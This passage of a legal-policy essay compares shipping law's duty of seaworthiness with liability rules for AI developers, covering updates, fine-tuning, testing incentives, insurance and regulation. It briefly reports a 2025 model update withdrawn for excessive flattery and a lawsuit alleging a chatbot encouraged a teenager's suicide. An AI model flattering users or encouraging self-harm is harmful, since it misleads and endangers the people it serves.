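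Tan, in *Being Seaworthy in Singapore*, accepts that satellites have given owners more control but argues against extending their duty to keep the ship seaworthy throughout the voyage. The convention does not say whether the voyage ends when the ship enters port, anchors or unloads. A carrier cannot rely on a surveyor's certificate from before departure to defeat a claim that the ship became unfit at sea. If the ship does become unfit, the carrier may be liable for delay if it stops for repairs and for unseaworthiness if it carries on.

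The last point seems overstated, because a carrier that stops for a sensible repair can argue that the delay was not its fault. The others are less serious for a hosted model, because the duty could end with the subscription and the developer can keep records of every version. Insurance may be a bigger obstacle. The Shipowners' Club, another insurer, warns members that their cover excludes claims resulting from a contractual promise of continuing seaworthiness.

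### Stages and updates

Under section 39(3) of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, when a voyage has stages that need different or further preparation, the insured impliedly warrants at the start of each stage that the ship is seaworthy in respect of that preparation. This requires more than a single promise at departure but less than a continuous duty. In *Bouillon v Lupton* (1863), steamers left Lyon for the Danube without the heavy equipment they would need at sea, and took it aboard at Marseille. They were seaworthy for the river stage because they had the equipment it required.

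The Court of Appeal applied the doctrine to a contract of carriage in *The Vortigern* (1899). A ship carrying copra (dried coconut) from the Philippines to Liverpool left Colombo without enough coal for the next stage, and the crew burned some of the cargo as fuel. The contract excused the owners for the crew's negligence, but they were still liable because they had warranted that the ship would have enough coal at the start of each stage.

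An update to a hosted model is a lot like a stop for coal, because the developer chooses the date, controls the model and can test it before releasing it again. The customer often cannot inspect the new version or refuse it. British consumer law already has a similar rule. When a contract lets a trader modify digital content, the Consumer Rights Act requires the modified version to meet the same standards of quality and fitness as the original.

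The shipping doctrine is too narrow in one respect, because it covers only the preparation that the new stage needs. An insured does not warrant the whole ship again at every coaling port. Loading coal does not affect the hull, but a change that shortens an AI model's reports could also change which flaws it finds. A warranty by stages for AI models would therefore have to cover the whole declared purpose each time. Similarly, under the Future of Life Institute's bill, courts would have to consider whether a developer retested its model after a material improvement, fine-tuning or a change in how it was deployed.

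It is also hard to say which changes begin a new stage. A developer may adjust a model's instructions and filters every week, and requiring a full warranty on each adjustment could discourage urgent repairs. A sensible rule would begin a new stage only when a change could noticeably affect the model's performance at its declared purpose. For urgent security fixes, the developer might warrant only that the new version is no worse than the old one.

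The doctrine of stages has become less important even in shipping law. In *The Makedonia* (1962), an English judge held that "the voyage" in the Hague Rules means the whole journey under the contract. The owner must take care that the ship has enough fuel for the first leg and proper arrangements for refuelling on the rest. That rule suits a route the owner can plan before departure, but a developer can hardly make proper arrangements at release for an update it has not yet designed.

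A warranty by stages also fails to protect customers when the developer leaves the model unchanged. Programmers adopt new frameworks and attackers discover new kinds of flaw, so a reviewer that was good at release may be inadequate a year later. To cover this, the law would have to impose a continuing duty or treat each subscription renewal as a new voyage. The second option has some merit, since a shipowner gives the warranty again for every voyage, however old the ship.

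### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts a model has more control over it than any owner has over a ship at sea. It can monitor complaints and replace or withdraw the model for everyone on the same day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A court applying due diligence would have had to decide how much weight those misgivings deserved, whereas under a warranty by stages it would only have had to decide whether the updated model was fit.

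Carey thinks constant monitoring from shore would make a continuing duty fairly easy to meet for remotely operated ships, at least where the control centre is concerned. The argument is stronger for hosted models, because the developer can repair the model itself remotely.

A developer might cite this control as a defence, arguing that a model is fit if its defects are easy to repair. In *Madras Electrical Supply v P&O* (1924), the court held that a ship was seaworthy even though it sailed without an emergency rope rigged, which the crew could have fitted in about a quarter of an hour with materials on board. But a blind spot that nobody has noticed is more like the porthole behind the cargo. A later patch also does not help a customer that has already relied on a clean report.

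A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download cannot withdraw them, which makes it more like a builder who has sold the ship. A warranty at release suits this case well because anyone can keep a copy of the original file as evidence. A continuing duty could require little more than publishing warnings and a corrected version, which users might never install.

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes liability depend on *the manufacturer's control*, which includes the ability to supply updates. While that control lasts, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover a hobbyist who gives model weights away.

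### Who answers after fine-tuning

A deployer can change a model by *fine-tuning* it (training it further on the deployer's own data). Legislators generally want the developer to answer for the model it supplied and the deployer to answer for major changes, but they differ on where responsibility passes from one to the other.

In the AI LEAD Act, a *substantial modification* is a deliberate change by a deployer that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. A deployer that makes such a change is liable as if it were the developer. The original developer avoids strict liability only for harm that the modification alone caused, so it could remain liable if a blind spot from its training of the model contributed.

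The Future of Life Institute's bill makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability because its model was altered. Routine fine-tuning never counts as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer must prove both that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm. For released weights, this exception might almost disappear, because people are known to fine-tune them and sometimes remove the safeguards. That may be the intention, but it would make developers liable for changes they could not see or stop.

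Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. A change that the manufacturer authorised is within its control. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service would therefore find it harder to deny responsibility for the results than one whose customer secretly altered a downloaded copy.

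As a rough test, guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 under the AI Act treat a business that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test is easy to apply but a poor guide to fitness, since a small amount of fine-tuning can ruin a model for a particular job.

### Four events in the life of the code reviewer

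Suppose the code-review customer could choose among three rules. Under a warranty at release or a warranty by stages, the developer is liable for unfitness no matter how careful it was. Under a continuing duty like the one in the Rotterdam Rules, the developer must take reasonable care throughout the subscription.

At release, the model has the blind spot imagined earlier, which careful testing did not find. The customer wins under either warranty, because release is also the first stage. Under the continuing duty, the customer loses if the attack comes in the first week. If the attack comes six months later, after a dozen other customers have reported missed flaws of the same type, the developer should already have investigated and either repaired the model or taken the type off its list. The continuing duty is therefore least demanding on the day of release and becomes more demanding as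 reports come in.

Next, a deployer buys access to the model and fine-tunes it to raise fewer false alarms. The fine-tuned version misses 8% of listed flaws, and one of the deployer's customers suffers a loss. Neither warranty makes the developer liable for the deterioration, because the model it supplied was fit. A warranty by stages would bind the deployer, which prepared and released the new version. Under a continuing duty, the developer might have to warn deployers that this kind of fine-tuning can make the model miss more flaws, especially if the developer sells the fine-tuning service.

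Experts can help to decide who caused the loss by running the original and fine-tuned versions on the application. If the original finds the flaw every time and the fine-tuned version never does, the deployer's change caused the failure. If both always miss it, the weakness probably came from the developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, fine-tuning to reduce false alarms is probably not a substantial modification, because it is easy to anticipate and doesn't change the tool's purpose. The deployer might still be liable, because the bill's definition of "design" includes fine-tuning, and anyone who designs a product counts as its developer.

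In the third event, the developer replaces the hosted model overnight with a cheaper version without telling anyone. The new version misses 5% of listed flaws. A warranty at release does not help the customer, because the model was fit when the developer released it. (If the developer still advertises 2% on its website when the customer renews, the customer may have a claim for breach of express warranty.) Under a warranty by stages, the developer is liable because the update began a new stage. The developer is probably also liable under the continuing duty. If the original 500 test cases were realistic, rerunning them would have produced about 25 misses instead of 6, and a careful developer would have noticed.

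The customer still has to prove which version reviewed its code. An unannounced update makes this difficult, so a court should require the developer to produce its records. A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by letting customers stay on a version identified by its date until they had tested the new one.

Finally, a bank runs the tool on its decades-old account-keeping software, which has nothing to do with the web, and the tool misses a serious flaw. Neither warranty covers this, since the developer offered the tool for web applications. The bank is like a merchant who sends a harbour barge across the Atlantic. This would change if the developer's sales staff had known about the plan and encouraged it, because a shipowner who agrees to a longer voyage warrants the ship for that voyage.

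A continuing duty might help the bank a little. If the developer can see that many customers are submitting old banking code, it would be reasonable to expect a warning in the report that the tool was not made for such code. But banks often insist that suppliers not look at their code, and a developer that has agreed to this is hardly careless if it fails to notice what the code was for.

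## How each rule affects testing, disclosure and insurance

The rule that decides who pays for a missed flaw also affects how hard a developer looks for flaws before release. Suppose the code-review developer could run one more $1 million test that would reveal any serious blind spot in the model. There is a 20% chance that the model has one. Repairing it would cost $2 million, and leaving it unrepaired would cost the customers a total of $20 million.

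Testing costs the developer $1 million, and one time in five it spends another $2 million repairing what it finds, for an average of $1.4 million. Without the test, customers lose $4 million on average, so the test is well worth running. But the developer will compare the $1.4 million with the amount it expects to have to pay, rather than with its customers' losses.

| Rule | Average cost to the developer of not testing | Does testing pay? |
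|---|---|---|
| No-fault warranty | $4 million | Yes |
| Due diligence, which the developer must prove | $4 million | Yes |
| Negligence, if customers prove carelessness 30% of the time | $1.2 million | No |
| Liability for statements only, if the developer stays silent | Nothing | No |

Under the due diligence rule, a developer whose unfit model caused a loss would have to pay unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Carriers bear a similar burden of proof under the Hague Rules when unseaworthiness has caused a loss. The $4 million figure for this rule assumes that a developer could never prove it had been careful if it skipped the test.

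Negligence narrowly fails to make testing worthwhile here. The test pays for itself once the developer has more than a 35% chance of having to compensate its customers, because 35% of $4 million is $1.4 million. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let some claimants reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness might raise the chance above that threshold. The same threshold applies to a no-fault warranty. If customers could prove unfitness only a quarter of the time, the developer would expect to pay $1 million if it didn't test, so it would still skip the test. The warranty does better only because unfitness is usually easier to prove than carelessness, especially when experts can rerun the model.

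The negligence figure is probably too high for purely financial losses. O'Neill and Damsky (*Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products*, 2025) note that most American states bar tort claims for such losses arising from a contractual relationship. The customers would have to sue under their contracts, which may cap what the developer owes. If the caps limited its total payments to $1 million, skipping the test would cost it only $200,000 on average.

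A developer that stays silent can also lose sales. If publishing a low miss rate would add more than $1.4 million in profit, the developer has a reason to test even if the law holds it only to its statements. It will then test whatever customers ask about, which may not include the blind spot.

A no-fault warranty and a duty of due diligence give different results when tests are imperfect. Suppose the $1 million test finds only 80% of blind spots. The rest would still cause an average loss of $800,000, which a careful developer would owe under the warranty but not under due diligence. If a second test costing $500,000 would find the remaining blind spots, and repairing them would cost an average of $80,000, the developer would run it under the warranty because the total of $580,000 is less than the expected loss. Under due diligence, the developer would run the second test only if it thought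 a court would expect it to.

A no-fault rule also makes a developer account for losses that no test could prevent when deciding whether to release a model. Weil argues that negligence cannot do this because it depends only on whether the developer took reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania decision holding that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

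### Reasons not to look

The calculation assumes that the developer can keep its test results to itself, but Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability is that results come out in court. A claimant's lawyer can use a company's own tests to show that its product could cause the harm and that the company knew. That knowledge also exposes the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company may therefore prefer not to run a test, or not to follow up a worrying result. Fear of bad publicity already discourages testing, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability makes this worse. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products or report hazards, and he sees no comparable system for AI.

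In his view, changing the liability rule would not solve the problem. Under negligence, a record of careful testing can help the developer's defence as well as the claimant's case. Strict liability makes the developer's knowledge less important, but punitive damages and large awards for pain and suffering would still depend on it. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, because the claimant no longer needs to prove fault.

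He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights. If someone uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was, whereas a developer that hosts the model can keep logs. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to release the weights. But under negligence a court might find that choice careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

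For a defect that customers can prove themselves, though, strict liability seems to give developers a better reason to look. Suppose repairing the blind spot costs $10 million instead of $2 million. A developer that finds it must pay for the repair or face almost certain liability for $20 million. Under negligence, a developer that has never looked expects to pay only $6 million if the blind spot exists, so it would refuse even a free test. Under a no-fault warranty, it would owe the full $20 million, so it would accept a free test. Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger when only the developer's records could connect the model to the harm.

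In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping good safety records protects a responsible developer. They rely on nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested that thorough records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. Likewise, a developer could not excuse skipping a cheap test by showing that its competitors skip it too. But nuclear regulators demand extensive records anyway, so the research is weak evidence of whether a company would keep them voluntarily.

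A warranty can reward disclosure if the developer is free to narrow its declared purpose. A developer that finds the blind spot could take that type of flaw off its list instead of repairing the model. It might lose some sales, but customers would know to check for the flaw in another way. The reward is smaller once customers have relied on the model, because they then learn from the announcement that they may have a claim. Liability probably discourages disclosure most at this point, when other customers most need the warning.

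Lawsuits also reveal information that developers would not have published. Ramakrishnan points to the complaint by the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Claimants who do not have to prove fault have less reason to look for such evidence. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making injured people prove more than they otherwise would, and he expects those who want punitive damages to investigate anyway. He also cites research suggesting that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. If that holds for AI developers, the amount they have to pay understates their incentive to test under every rule.

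### Losses too large to pay, and caps

A developer cannot pay more than it owns, and Ramakrishnan thinks this makes strict liability a poor rule for catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster | Developer's own expected loss | Expected loss to everyone |
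|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, at $60 million including its own expected loss. The comprehensive programme would be by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes, because it owes nothing if it satisfies the court.

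On Ramakrishnan's figures, this works for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If the advanced programme satisfies a court, it costs the developer $50 million in all, less than $60 million. But no developer guided only by these costs would spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, whatever a court required. When a disaster would cost forty times what the developer owns, neither rule gives it enough reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence, and adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

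A legal cap on liability has a similar effect on a company that could afford to pay more. Shipowners can limit their liability according to the size of the ship, as in *The Nicholas H*. The cap makes the owner's maximum loss predictable and therefore easier to insure, but it also means the owner does not bear the full cost of sending out an unfit ship.

The harm a cap does depends on its level. In the code-review example, a no-fault warranty with a cap above $7 million still makes the $1 million test worthwhile, since a 20% chance of paying $7 million has an expected cost of $1.4 million. With a cap between $2 million and $7 million, the developer would not pay for the test, but it would repair a blind spot it happened to learn about. With a cap below $2 million, it would be cheaper to leave even a known blind spot in place. Removing the cap whenever the developer knew of the defect would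 solve this last problem, but it would also give the developer another reason not to look for defects.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues describe the limit as the maximum insurance available to the industry. They point out that the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do, but they think caps could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. That would work only if developers had to meet the standards to get the cap, because a developer that got it without running the required tests would have no reason to run them.

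### Ships worth more at the bottom of the sea

Insurance can weaken an owner's incentives further. Under a *valued policy*, the shipowner and the insurers agreed in advance what the ship was worth, and the insurers paid that sum if it was lost. According to Hansard, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Stafford Northcote, told Parliament in February 1876 that an owner who over-insured his ship might find that "his loss may even become his gain". In one case the agreed value was £36,000, although the owner's own evidence was that the damaged ship would be worth no more than £15,000 after repairs. By contrast, the law forbade a seaman to insure his wages, in case he became careless about the ship.

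Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and member of Parliament who campaigned for safer ships, explained why insurers seldom refused rotten ones. His book *Our Seamen* (1873) reproduced a £5,500 policy on a steamship that 45 underwriters had shared, none of them risking more than £150. Another underwriter's records showed an average of 23 new risks a day, which left no time to inspect anything. An underwriter who disputed a claim would also lose future business from brokers, who wanted quick settlements. Plimsoll described a ship that sank with everyone aboard after its owners had bought it for £7,500 and insured it for £10,000.

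The merchants' warranty of seaworthiness did little for the people on board. Shipowners were excluding it in their bills of lading, and merchants could insure their cargo. Sailors had the most at stake but could go to prison for refusing to sail. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety* reports that in the 1850s an inspector of prisons found that nine of 12 prisoners in the jails of south-west England were sailors serving 12 weeks for refusing to go to sea in ships they thought unseaworthy.

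Plimsoll wrongly told the Royal Commission prompted by his campaign that there had been only three official inquiries into wrecks in 1869, when there had been 37. Lifeboat magazine's *The Unseaworthy Ships' Commission* reprints a summary of the commission's preliminary report, in which the commissioners corrected him but gave him credit for exposing deaths caused by shipowners' neglect. Plimsoll wanted to stop owners insuring a ship for more than two-thirds of its value, so that they would always lose something if it sank. The commissioners thought this limit impracticable.

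Parliament turned to inspection and criminal law. An Act of 1873 allowed the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping, to detain ships it believed unsafe. The *Merchant Shipping Act, 1876* made it a crime to send a British ship to sea in a state likely to endanger life. According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Merchant Shipping Act Text*, an accused owner had a defence if he proved that he had used "all reasonable means" to make the ship seaworthy, or that sending it out was reasonable in the circumstances. Another section required owners to use all reasonable means to keep the ship seaworthy for its crew throughout the voyage, and no contract could remove that duty. British law still has a similar provision, under the heading *Obligation of shipowners as to seaworthiness*.

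Parliament's criminal offence combined a standard of reasonable care with a burden of proof on the owner, the same combination that makes skipping the test cost the code-review developer $4 million. Parliament also imposed a duty to sailors that owners could not exclude, about fifty years before British cargo owners got one under the Hague Rules. Northcote had proposed a compulsory warranty for cargo and passengers in 1876, but Parliament did not enact it. Charles Norwood, a shipowner in the Commons, warned that owners would avoid the bill's insurance rules by insuring in Paris, Vienna or St Petersburg.

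The new laws did not end the problem, because owners could still choose where to mark the load line, which showed how deeply the ship could safely sit in the water. The law did not fix its position until 1894. In the 1876 debate, Edward Reed, a naval architect and member of Parliament, cited a newspaper report that owners in one northern port were placing the line to evade the rule or make it look ridiculous. AI developers that set their own safety thresholds have a similar freedom, though more people are watching what they choose.

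Joseph Chamberlain, then President of the Board of Trade, tried again to restrict over-insurance with a bill in 1884. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that he wanted to put owners' self-interest "on the side of safety". He quoted a circular in which shareholders in a steamship company said that owners who insured their own ships lost fewer of them. The Spectator's *Mr Chamberlain and the Shipowners* repeats his example of a £6,000 ship with £9,000 of insurance. When it sank, the managing owner returned the shareholders' capital and paid them a 24% profit. But the shareholders behind the circular were promoting a self-insurance scheme, and Hansard records Chamberlain's admission that he did not know how much insurance most lost ships had carried, because insurance was a private contract. Hansard also shows that by July the Commons was discussing the bill's withdrawal. These examples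 show that over-insurance could be very profitable, but nobody could say how many ships were lost because of it.

### What an insurer would have to check

An insurer that covered the code-review developer's liability would face a problem similar to the underwriters'. Suppose it cannot tell which developers have run the $1 million test, so it charges them all the same premium. If half of them test, claims average $2 million per developer, and each pays at least that much. A developer that tests spends another $1.4 million without lowering its premium. Developers would therefore stop testing, and the premium would rise to more than $4 million.

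The insurer can prevent this by covering only developers that run the test and repair what they find. Each developer would then spend $1.4 million on average and pay a small premium. Insurance would preserve the incentive that a no-fault warranty creates, and the insurer would do some of a regulator's work. It is better placed to do this than a Victorian underwriter with £150 at risk and 22 other policies to sign that day, because it can rerun a model cheaply if the developer gives it access.

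For the code reviewer, a sensible insurer would want separate results for each type of flaw, from tests of the version customers use on realistic code. It would also want the developer to repeat the tests after any important update.

Ship insurers can rely on most ships not sinking at once. An insurer of this developer would most likely pay nothing, but if claims did come, they would total $20 million and all arise from the same blind spot. Insuring many developers would spread the risk, though less so if their models shared the same weakness. An insurer might reasonably limit its cover, or exclude AI failures from a general business policy and price them separately.

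Another kind of policy could pay customers a fixed sum if the model missed more than 2% of flaws in an agreed test. Claims would be quick to settle because nobody would have to argue about carelessness or whether the breach caused a particular loss. But a customer that lost $4 million because of a blind spot in the model would receive nothing if the overall miss rate stayed within 2%.

### The case for regulation before release

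Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule is enough for the most advanced models. Society depends on a few companies to discover what these models might do, and liability gives those companies reasons not to investigate or disclose it. He considers several ways for legislatures to correct this. A developer could owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose a harm, or if it had not hired credible independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors could be personally liable if they had not used such evaluators or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer was using.

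He doubts that these measures would fully offset the incentives that liability creates. He therefore wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that developers comply. He has changed his mind since 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing.

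His case is convincing for catastrophes, where losses could exceed what a developer could pay and most victims would have no contract with it. The shipping history supports him, since promises between shipowners and merchants did not protect sailors. It also suggests that inspection has limits. The Royal Commission noted that official surveys of emigrant and passenger ships had not prevented considerable loss of life, and it worried that the government would become responsible for how owners built and ran their ships.

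The case is weaker for a product like the code reviewer. Its developer can probably pay for the harm, and its customers can rerun the model to prove that it was unfit. A regulator would have to choose tests for thousands of declared purposes, whereas a warranty leaves that choice to developers, who know their models better and would be liable if they chose badly. Both approaches can also apply to the same product. A Victorian shipowner who sent out a rotten ship could be prosecuted for endangering the crew and also face a claim from a merchant with cargo aboard, unless the bill of lading excluded the merchant's claim.
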